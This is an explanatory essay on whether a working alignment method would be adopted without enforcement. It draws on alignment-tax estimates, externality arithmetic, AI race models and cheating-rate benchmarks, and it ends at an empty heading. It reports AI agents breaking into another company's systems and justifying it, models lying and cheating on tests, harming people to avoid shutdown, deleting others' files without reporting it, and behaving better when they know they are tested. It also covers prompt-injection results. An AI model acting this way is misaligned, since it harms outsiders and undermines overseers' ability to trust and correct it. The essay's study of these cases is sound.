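# Is solving AI alignment enough, or must AI companies also be made to comply?

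## What would be settled if alignment were solved, and what would not?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, within agreed limits. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. This worry became an engineering problem once companies began to sell large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and that now operate computers and carry out research projects. Most of the argument about alignment is over whether researchers can find a method that works. If they do, somebody still has to use it on every system where it matters, and that decision rests mostly with executives who have competitors to think about. Would technical success be enough, or would someone still have to make the companies comply?

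One example of an alignment failure comes from the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that act through software rather than only answering) running at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent's reasoning from an investigation by the evaluation group METR. The agent noted that the break-in was outside the intended scope, but also that the task was impossible otherwise and that its peers were doing it, and concluded that they should carry on. The agents did refrain from tricking people into helping them, according to *An Alien Mind* by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). So they had learned part of what OpenAI wanted, but not enough to keep them from doing damage.

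OpenAI is a developer, a company that trains AI models. A hospital that pays for a model to summarise patient records merely deploys AI, and The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* points out that the EU's AI Act has separate duties for such organisations. A frontier model is among the most capable in existence at the time, as GPT-3 was in 2020 and OpenAI's Astra models are now. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its agents but still bore some of the harm. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the decision and so does not enter the decider's accounts.

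Enforcement means checking whether someone follows a rule and penalizing them if they do not. A food inspector who can close a kitchen enforces hygiene rules. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive. That decision may be admirable, but it is not enforcement, because OpenAI was applying its own standard to its own model.

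Nobody yet has a method that solves alignment. Developers mostly either reward a model for behaviour that fits a written specification or steer it towards the better-behaved parts of the human text it learned from. Pachocki describes the reward approach as effective on average but brittle in unfamiliar situations, and says that the steering can fail under further training on very hard goals. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Leading researchers disagree about how close a solution is. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Eliezer Yudkowsky said in an August 2026 debate, published by gustaf (2026) as *Transcript*, that he expects the alignment of superhuman systems to be beyond current human institutions; his opponent,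 Geoffrey Irving, signalled strong disagreement. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who recently joined its board, gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will work out the rest (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Much of this disagreement is about future models. Even Leike told Transformer, for *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because the models of early 2026 were not really superhuman.

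### Four things that "solved" can mean

Grant the optimists their success. "Alignment is solved" could then describe any of four situations:

1. A method exists that makes models do what their developers and users intend.
2. A developer can afford to use the method.
3. The developer applies it to every model it runs, including those that only its own staff use.
4. All the relevant developers do the same.

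Research can produce an alignment method and help make it affordable. Whether a company uses the method throughout its work, and whether the whole industry adopts it, depends on what organisations decide.

Even if an alignment method exists, it can go out of date. In an earlier post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written when ChatGPT was new, Leike warned that at some point more capable models will not respond to the techniques that work on weaker ones. If so, researchers would need a new solution every few model generations, and alignment would only ever be solved for the models of the time. It is still worth making the generous assumption that the method keeps working as models improve, because any problem that remains is then not a technical one.

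Whether aligning a system is practical for a developer depends on what researchers call the alignment tax, which is the extra expense, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The Alignment Forum's entry *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning its model, so it has no reason not to. At the maximum, aligning a model makes it useless, and the developer must choose between an unaligned system and no system. Actual methods presumably fall in between.

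Leike's post puts rough numbers on the tax, using InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guessed that it cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. The work took about nine months, though by the time he wrote his team could do the equivalent in three, since it could reuse data and code. Lost performance is harder to price, and Leike's suggestion is to ask how much extra computation the aligned model needs to catch up. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computation, a tax of 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike says 40%, but that counts the first answer as an extra.)

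The tax can also be negative, because an unaligned model is often unhelpful. In OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. This is the optimists' best evidence, although Leike adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions and other safety measures, which may make a model less useful when it refuses a legitimate request.

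The size of alignment tax that a company can accept depends on what the model is for. Leike thought that 10% might be prohibitive for a product in a competitive market. But suppose a company uses AI systems for alignment research, and their work would cost 1% of the next model's budget if the systems were not aligned. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11% of the budget, which the company could accept. Researchers can reduce the tax but cannot make anyone pay what remains. *Alignment Tax* reports that Christiano treats reducing the tax and finding companies and governments willing to pay it as separate remedies.

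A company that can afford the method may still not use it everywhere. It will probably start with the products it sells, because customers will complain if those misbehave but not about models they never see. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents began breaking loose within OpenAI in May 2026, about two months before agents started hacking other companies. The three are committed opponents of building superhuman AI, and their account reads that way, but it matters here because the trouble began inside the company. A developer that aligned only the models it shipped would have missed it. Internal models also increasingly help to build the next ones, so a fault in one of them could spread to many models that customers use.

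Every developer would also have to use the solution, because one careful company does little to protect Hugging Face from agents run by a careless one. Pachocki wants today's voluntary safety policies to become "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, even though he is chief scientist of a company that such a rule would bind. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in December 2025 that safe AI was possible but would not arrive without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks that society accepts elsewhere. By the following October, judging by The Information's headline, he had come to doubt that it was possible at all. Both men distinguish what researchers might achieve from what companies would do with it.

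### When every system is aligned and things still go wrong

AI systems that each do what their developers and users intend might still cause harm together, just as drivers who all obey the law can produce a traffic jam. People often confuse this limit of alignment with the problem of adoption. One can distinguish the two by asking whether the harm would still have happened if every developer had applied the alignment method. A good method would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might well not have prevented a flood of polite AI-written objections from overwhelming a planning office.

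The research literature also separates the two. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work on AI safety and AI ethics, lists "Race incentives make safety a collective-action problem" and "Individual safety does not establish collective safety" as separate themes. The second was the rarest theme in the review, appearing in only six papers across the two fields. *Institutional AI* (2026) tries to explain how collective harm would arise by looking at how agents are connected. In a dense network, agents coordinate quickly but errors also spread quickly, while in a sparse one, errors stay local but corrections spread poorly. According to the paper, past some point, repairing individual agents no longer stabilizes the group.

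Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes the broadest case. In a November 2026 paper, he claims that alignment is not well defined, that it is not solvable where it is defined, and that solving it would not be sufficient.

The definition can be challenged because people want different things, often do not know what they want, and change their minds, sometimes because of the AI systems they use. Judging a system by its results does not help, since almost any bad outcome can look "unintended" afterwards. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Everyone would have called it aligned. If Transformers later did great harm, a judge who looked only at consequences would have to call the same act misaligned. He proposes fixing the target in advance. Defining alignment by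 what developers and users intend, within agreed limits, mostly does this. It leaves open whose intentions ought to count, a serious question but a separate one from whether companies would use a method that works.

Großmann argues that nobody can guarantee an AI system will behave well in every situation an open world might produce. He cites mathematical limits to certifying complex programs, the imperfect stand-ins for human wishes that developers use in training, and scale. A system that fails once in a million requests and handles a hundred million a day fails a hundred times a day. He concedes that narrow goals are achievable under restricted conditions, and that the mathematical results concern worst cases, so they do not show that every system is hard to verify. This leaves an argument against perfect alignment, but a company does not need a method to be perfect before adopting it.

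The claim about sufficiency matters most here because it grants that the individual system is aligned. Some of Großmann's examples don't involve a group of AI systems. In one, a hacking gang meets unfamiliar software and would normally give up. Instead, an aligned model explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts some code, and the gang gets in, even though each request was permissible by itself. Others involve groups. Shen and colleagues built teams of agents from models trained to follow the written principles Anthropic uses for its model Claude, and found that the teams met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. De Marzo and colleagues found that pressure to conform could drive a population of agents to the opposite of the position each held by default.

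Großmann concludes from such cases that alignment "does not compose". If each model's alignment is the reason for releasing it, the model has to stay aligned when it interacts with other aligned models. If the group needs a separate test, the alignment of its members did not guarantee the alignment of the group. The same problem returns when a certified group is exposed to people, institutions and changing incentives.

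The argument is logically sound, since a guarantee about the parts is not a guarantee about the whole, but the evidence for it is weaker. Großmann acknowledges that the group studies use different notions of alignment and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The teams in Shen's experiment may have behaved worse because working together brought out faults that each model already had, in which case better alignment of each model would help. The results fit that explanation as well as they fit Großmann's. He also considers the objection that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every social ill. He replies that in a complex society nobody can tell in advance which small changes will grow into catastrophes. That is a good reason to keep watching, but it doesn't establish how likely such a catastrophe is. Nobody has yet measured how much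 harm a world of fully aligned systems would do.

Collective harm might require its own rules, such as limits on automated submissions to public bodies, even if every developer were conscientious. But it would be the only problem left only once every developer had applied the alignment method to every model. A summary posted beneath Christiano's 2019 talk *AI alignment landscape* includes both problems, dividing policy work into improving society's ability to pay the technical tax and improving its ability to handle AI's effects. The following sections discuss paying that tax and what happens if some developers are unwilling to.

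## Would companies use a working alignment method without being made to?

Suppose the method works, keeps working as models improve, and is open to any developer that wants it. People who think developers would still need pushing rarely lay out their reasoning in full, but it comes to something like this:

1. Using the method costs money, time or performance.
2. Part of the harm it prevents would fall on people other than the developer.
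3. A developer that skips the method gains on rivals that use it.
4. One failure at one developer can hurt everyone.

If the four premises are true, some developers will skip the method, others will feel pressure to skip it too, and the public cannot protect itself by dealing only with careful developers. So somebody has to make all developers use it. That conclusion needs more support than the four premises provide, since a badly designed rule could do more damage than the negligence it targets. But most of the disagreement is about the premises.

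Opponents reject different premises of this argument, and someone can reject one without rejecting the others. Optimists about the technology deny that the method costs anything on balance, because aligned models are better products. Others accept that there is a cost but think the developer would bear most of the harm from skipping it, since a company that loses control of its AI system is likely to be the first victim. Free-market writers deny that a company can get ahead by skipping alignment when customers can buy from someone else. People who trust in trial and error doubt that a single failure would be too severe to recover and learn from.

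Christiano offered two ways to deal with the cost of alignment, which *Alignment Tax* traces to a talk he gave in 2020. Developers can pay this tax, or researchers can lower it, either by advancing the kinds of AI that are already easy to align or by making the existing kinds easier to align. Enforcement is one way to get developers to pay, as are persuasion, subsidies and conscientious executives. Lowering the tax also makes enforcement easier, because a legislature will more readily impose a burden of 5% than one of 50%, and companies will resist it less. Rohin Shah, commenting on *AI alignment landscape*, noted that Christiano's diagram includes a tax on alignment but none on making AI systems competent. Presumably developers will pay for competence anyway, and the market optimists think the same is true of alignment.

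Writers on AI governance tend to think that developers will adopt some alignment methods voluntarily. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) note that the same technique often makes a model both safer and more useful, and companies already pay for usefulness. Companies are more likely to neglect work that reduces the danger to everyone else without improving the product. The paper therefore recommends that governments and foundations concentrate on that work, because funding the rest may only replace money that companies would have spent. This is the externality argument, in which even a competent and well-meaning developer can neglect safety work if it ignores harm that it will never have to pay for.

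### An invented example

Whether a company adopts a safety measure voluntarily can depend on how much of the harm from an accident it would bear itself. Suppose a measure costs a developer $100 million and lowers the chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of harm by one percentage point. The expected benefit to society is $500 million, five times the cost. But the developer counts only the harm it would bear through damages, lost sales and a lower share price, so the measure pays off for the company only if that share is more than a fifth of the total. If the share is a tenth, the measure is worth $50 million to the company, which skips it. If the share is three tenths, the measure is worth $150 million and the company adopts it voluntarily.

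More generally, let *s* be the developer's share of the harm, *d* the cut in the probability of an accident, *H* the size of the harm and *c* the cost of the measure. Let *b* be the extra profit if the measure also makes the product better. The developer adopts the measure when

*s* × *d* × *H* + *b* > *c*.

The optimists' case is mostly about *b*. If the measure in the example also brought in $60 million from happier customers, the company that bears a tenth of the harm would gain $110 million and adopt it after all. The externality argument is mostly about *s*, which bankruptcy can limit. A developer worth $5 billion cannot lose more than that, so it bears at most a tenth of a $50 billion harm, whatever a court decides. Richer developers have more to lose, which is an argument for an industry of a few very valuable companies.

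Competition can change the result again. Suppose the measure delays a release by a month, and competitors take $80 million of sales as a result. The total cost is then $180 million, and even the company that bears three tenths of the harm decides against the measure. A rule that delayed every competitor equally would remove most of the $80 million loss, so this company might well lobby for one. The company that bears a tenth of the harm would still save $50 million by quietly ignoring the rule. The first company would therefore comply if it were assured that its rivals would too, but the second would have to be inspected. Formal race models, in which rivals choose between speed and safety, can be used to study whether real competition works like this.

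Guest and colleagues also describe a less obvious problem, which they call the "dangerous valley". Alignment work can make a system safe enough for the developer to release but not safe enough for the release to be good for society. As an invented example, suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer $1 billion, and that an accident would do $50 billion of harm, a tenth of which would fall on the developer. If the risk of an accident is 30%, the developer's expected loss is $1.5 billion, so it doesn't release the system. If alignment work then reduces the risk to 10%, the developer's expected loss falls to $500 million and it releases the system, which exposes society to an expected harm of $5 billion. Leaving aside what customers gain, the release is worth it for society only if the risk is below 2%.

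A method that works could carry the system all the way across the valley, but the developer decides how much of the method to apply. Once the risk is low enough for a profitable release, every further improvement has to pay for itself out of the developer's tenth. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, so that a regulator could block a release that carries more risk than society will accept.

### Why the market might be enough

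The best evidence that companies would use a working alignment method voluntarily is that they have already adopted one, training on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The original GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so it might follow a question with more questions. Training on human feedback made it answer the question. Researchers including Christiano and Leike had developed the technique in 2017, partly with safety in mind. OpenAI made its InstructGPT models, which were trained this way, the default for paying customers in January 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. By the end of 2023, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had chat models trained in a similar way. No law required companies to use the method, and it spread through the industry in about two years because it made their products much better.

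Leike describes something similar, on a smaller scale, in *Alignment is not solved*. Users could see some of the models he lists behaving badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on the tests for its own code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and xAI's Grok 4 called itself MechaHitler. Anthropic began to measure alignment with an automated auditor, an AI agent that puts another model into tempting situations while a third model judges how it behaves. Between May and November 2025, each new generation of Claude scored better than the last, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. The remedies were simple. For example, Leike's colleagues made some extra training examples and prompts to stop models from harming people to avoid being shut down, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the behaviour almost disappeared in their tests. If alignment usually costs that little, the invented $100 million is far too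 pessimistic.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses this record to dispute the claim that AI companies are racing to the bottom on safety. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) agrees that companies are racing, but argues that the pressure to release new models has given them strong reasons to build better alignment tools. He cites the same automated auditor and the same falling rates of misbehaviour.

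He also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Searching for Safety* that nobody knows beforehand which precautions will make people safe. Wildavsky therefore preferred resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and learn from them, to anticipation, the attempt to predict harm and prevent it. People learn something from each correction that makes the next one easier. On this view, a regulator that halts development because the next step might be dangerous also halts the learning that would have made the step safe. This is a serious objection to enforcement, especially to rules that prescribe a particular method. A 2022 law requiring every developer to use human feedback exactly as OpenAI did for InstructGPT would have been out of date within a couple of years.

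Owners, like customers, have an interest in alignment. A bank gains nothing from trading software that might empty its accounts, and a chief executive who cared nothing for strangers would still want to survive. This self-interest gives developers a reason to align their systems, but a weaker one than it seems. An executive may consider only the danger to themselves or their family, while a government ought to consider the danger to everybody. People also risk their lives for much less than control of a technology like this.

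A more hawkish version of the argument, in circulation since 2023, is that alignment wins the race. On this view, the press, the public, company boards and the security services will start to pay attention as AI systems become more powerful, much as governments that had ignored covid in February 2020 were ordering lockdowns in March. Nobody will let a company deploy a system that might well kill everyone, so the developer or country that can convince people its system is safe will be the one that gets to use it. This is a persuasive reason to invest in alignment, but an odd one for doing without enforcement, because much of the expected pressure would come from people with the power to forbid a release.

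Rinehart's case relies on alignment having improved while companies were competing hard, but that doesn't establish that competition caused the improvement. Leike had been nervous enough earlier in 2025 to write an internal memo about the problem, so worried employees may deserve some of the credit. xAI faced the same competitive pressure, yet Rinehart calls it "a different story altogether". Even one such exception is worrying if a single failure can hurt everyone. Rinehart also concedes that nobody can guarantee the trend will continue after the next large jump in capability.

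Trial and error works when the errors are small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from, as when a coding model cheats on its tests. Leike, who supplied most of Rinehart's evidence, does not assume that good methods will spread by themselves. He writes that "knowing how to do it is not enough to win", and that someone could quite easily make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.

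### Where customers cannot help

Customers can reward a careful developer only if they notice the difference its care makes, and with rare disasters they usually won't. A company that runs a 1% chance of catastrophe every year has about a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one. Until a catastrophe happens, its products look as safe as those of a rival that paid to remove the risk, and customers notice only the rival's higher price.

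Customers also have no say over models that a developer runs only for its own staff. The developer is then its own customer, and Guest and colleagues point out that a company gets more out of an internal chatbot that does what the company wants. That gives it a reason to fix whatever annoys its employees, but much less reason to worry about Hugging Face.

Customers also miss some harms that happen in front of them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents so far. Agents that did more than they were asked account for 43% of the reports, and destructive actions, such as deleting files, account for 17%. Only 1.2% involve tampering with tests, and 0.4% involve hidden backdoors. Agents may rarely leave backdoors, or people may rarely find them, and we can't tell which from complaints alone.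 The project rates about four fifths of the incidents as negligible or minor, so the market is getting plenty of feedback about small, obvious failures but little about the rest.

Even experts with the full record can miss cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a monitoring model read all of an agent's reasoning and actions during a test, and still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. A researcher who tested Anthropic's newest public model found almost no cheating at first and suspected that the few cases were grading software errors. A closer look showed that the model had been lying about which numbers its solutions used (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). A customer in a hurry would probably have accepted the work.

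Sometimes customers want an AI to help them do harm. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human feedback in two rounds, first to make it as helpful as possible and then to make it refuse dangerous requests. An outside tester found that between the two rounds it would help with anything. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. Demand for obedient products explains the first round but not the second, which made the model less obedient to some of its users. OpenAI carried out the second round though no law required it, and apparently never considered selling the earlier version. So concern for its reputation can lead a company to protect outsiders too, at least when the harm would make headlines that name the company.

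### Cheating rates in December 2026

If the market were spreading good alignment methods, the models on sale should behave about equally well. At the start of December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published a test of this, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

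| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

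The worst model cheated almost eighty times as often as the best. Google made both the worst model and one that cheated in only 8% of runs, so the table doesn't simply divide companies that care from companies that don't. The worst model belongs to an older generation of Flash, Google's line of smaller, faster models, so size or age could explain much of the difference. Size probably isn't the only factor, because Anthropic cut its rate from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which looks more like the result of better training than of a bigger model. Outsiders cannot test this properly because developers seldom publish the size of their closed models.

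Some companies may also lack the ability. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, often come from companies with less money, which may not know how to do what OpenAI does. That explanation is less plausible for xAI or Google. Google's results on another of the tracker's tests suggest that priorities matter. This test measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, two Gemini 4 models did best, with a chance of about 2.5% or less that an attacker would succeed, while attacks on the weakest model, from Nvidia, succeeded 94.3% of the time over 15 attempts. So Google can lead the field on a safety problem. It may have worked harder on prompt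 injection because business customers fear it, or its methods may suit that problem better.

Effort could plausibly explain some of the rest. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer, thinks the risk from misaligned AI is "very elastic to how much people try". Grok's score also fits Rinehart's remark about xAI eight months earlier. But nobody has published what each company spent on the problem, so we can't tell from the tracker whether a company did not try or tried and failed.

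The scores have wide margins of error. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the order of the leading models may mean little. Gray Swan pays for its public tests but also sells private ones to developers. Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. In a trap set by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the instructions that the exercise was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single environment, but if the effect is general, the best scores in the table make the models look better behaved than they are.

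None of this shows that good methods spread automatically. The market should be best at fixing failures like cheating on ordinary work, which happens often and usually hurts the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both got the cheating rate below 5% in their best models, yet other companies were still selling models that cheated more than half the time. An optimist can fairly reply that those companies may catch up within a year, or that people who buy a cheap model for unimportant jobs know what to expect. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that public scores will start a "race to the top", according to InternetUA. Scores might have that effect on the kinds of failure that a public test can measure.

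### Seat belts and starter motors

Car safety devices have spread in both ways. Early motorists started their engines with a hand crank, which could break an arm if the engine kicked back. Cadillac fitted an electric starter to its 1912 models. Drivers loved it because they could start a car without strength or getting out in the rain. Other manufacturers had to follow, without American lawmakers needing to get involved. Even Ford's Model T, which was built to be cheap, had an electric starter from 1919.

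It took one set of rules to get seat belts into cars and another to get people to wear them. Ford offered belts as an option on its 1956 models, and by one account only 2% of buyers paid the extra $27. A few states began to require belts in new cars in the early 1960s, and the federal government required them in all new passenger cars from 1968, but in 1983 only about 14% of Americans wore one. In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear belts. Other states followed, and usage rose to about half by 1990 and about nine in ten by the late 2010s. An AI developer could similarly have an alignment method but use it on only some of its models.

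Training a model to follow instructions is like fitting a car with an electric starter. It prevents some accidents, but people buy it because it makes the product easier to use. Protection against a rare catastrophe is more like a seat belt, which is a nuisance every day and useful perhaps once in a lifetime. Most motorists in 1956 would not pay $27 to protect themselves, so it is hard to see why a company would reliably pay $100 million to protect strangers. An AI developer could not defend itself, as car manufacturers could, by saying that it sold customers what they wanted and that they were mostly risking their own lives, because its failure would harm people who never bought anything from it.

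## Does competition lead developers to spend less on safety?

The developer in the invented example knew that a month's delay would cost it $80 million in sales. Real developers can't know this in advance, because it depends on how fast their rivals go, and their rivals are also guessing how fast others will go. Economists and philosophers study this problem with race models, which treat developers as players in a game. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Much of the argument about competition rests on these models, because AI companies have not published figures showing how their rivals affect their safety spending.

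### The price of a narrow lead

Most later models refer back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford paper that models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, *c*, and picks a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

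A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins as long as the system is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the model, alignment is already solved, in the sense that every team knows how to be completely safe, and the only drawback of safety is that it slows teams down. The model is therefore a fair test of whether developers would use a safety method that works.

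The neatest result is for a race in which every team can see how capable the others are. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the team in second place, and let the leader choose safety *s*. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its system would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. The runner-up is indifferent when

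*s* − Δ = *s* × (1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ / *e*.

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would overtake it.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. The runner-up could win by dropping to 0.2, but winning would then be worth only 0.2 to it, the same as losing (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win at 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get from losing. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to be totally safe. If the two teams are exactly level, they take no precautions.

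More teams usually make things worse because they narrow the lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and some maximum, the average gap between first and second place is a third of the maximum with two teams and a sixth with five. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when the maximum is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
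|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The risk is lowest in every column when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. This is because a team cuts corners on safety when it knows it is weak, or when it is strong but sees a rival just behind it, and a team without any information has neither reason. Adding teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting (its maximum is 5 instead of 1), the risk at an enmity of 0.5 falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

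Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, merging them and agreeing on common aims, all of which reduce enmity or the number of competitors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, builds on this. They believed that many AI companies would prefer to take fewer risks than competition pushes them to take. If so, the companies have a collective action problem, in which each would be careful if it could count on the others to be careful too. The paper lists five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, large gains if everyone cooperates, small losses for a company that cooperates while others don't, small gains from cheating, and large losses if everyone cheats.

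Some of these factors depend partly on what companies believe, so companies can change them without changing the technology. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on research problems and opening more of the work to oversight. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its rivals to cut corners on safety has less reason to avoid doing the same.

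### Racing for something not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

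In this model, a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain from it only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, competition reduces safety so much that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

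In an invented example, a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, doom means a loss of 200 for every firm, and the chance of doom is 40% whoever wins. The winner can then expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, which is worse than the 0 every firm would get if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others carry on can expect −80, because it still faces the risk of doom and has given up the chance to gain 100. Each firm would therefore rather build AGI itself than let another firm build it.

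This helps explain why executives who warn that AI might kill everyone are spending billions of dollars on it. *The Suicide Region*, Tan's model of the race between the United States and China, addresses a similar puzzle. Textbook investment theory predicts that players will wait when a technology is extremely uncertain, but both countries are speeding up. The explanation also makes it easier to believe companies that ask for regulation while they race. As Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, a constraint on the whole industry reduces the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety.

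The critical number also determines how extra resources affect safety. More resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but they make it safer below the critical number and more dangerous above it. One possible explanation is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI has a reason to spend part of any new money on making sure it survives AGI's arrival. A firm that expects to lose from AGI is racing only because coming second would be worse, so it has more reason to spend the money on getting there first. If that is right, a limit on computer chips could backfire in an industry of two or three developers and help in an industry of ten. This is hard to apply because nobody knows the critical number for the real industry.

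### Are two rivals worse than ten?

A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached a different conclusion about the number of developers. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who choose how tightly to restrict what they build. Looser restrictions make a technology stronger, but past some unknown threshold it destroys everybody. The risk depends on the developer with the loosest restrictions, so any developer that is more careful gives up strength without making anyone safer. All developers therefore end up with equally loose restrictions, at the level set by the one that cares most about winning.

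Competition between two developers can create a high risk of catastrophe even if neither cares much about winning. Suppose both think a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. If being 1% stronger than a rival improves the odds of beating it by about 3%, the formula in Polborn's worked example gives a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the same advantage improves the odds by about 35%, because small leads are decisive, the chance is 42%. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which every developer is as reckless as possible, because none can reduce the danger by being careful alone.

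More rivals lower the risk in this model. With ten developers, the 42% falls to 21% and the 7% to 3%. A developer with nine rivals is unlikely to beat them all by loosening its restrictions slightly, so it has less to gain from doing so. Polborn points out that a catastrophe would still be just as bad for that developer, however many others died.

The models reach different results because a different thing is scarce in each. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, an extra firm takes a share of a fixed pool of resources. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it narrows the leader's advantage, and in Polborn's, it mainly reduces everyone's chance of winning. All of them imply that a lone developer would be more careful than two rivals, but they differ on whether a regulator should welcome a fourth or fifth competitor.

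### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

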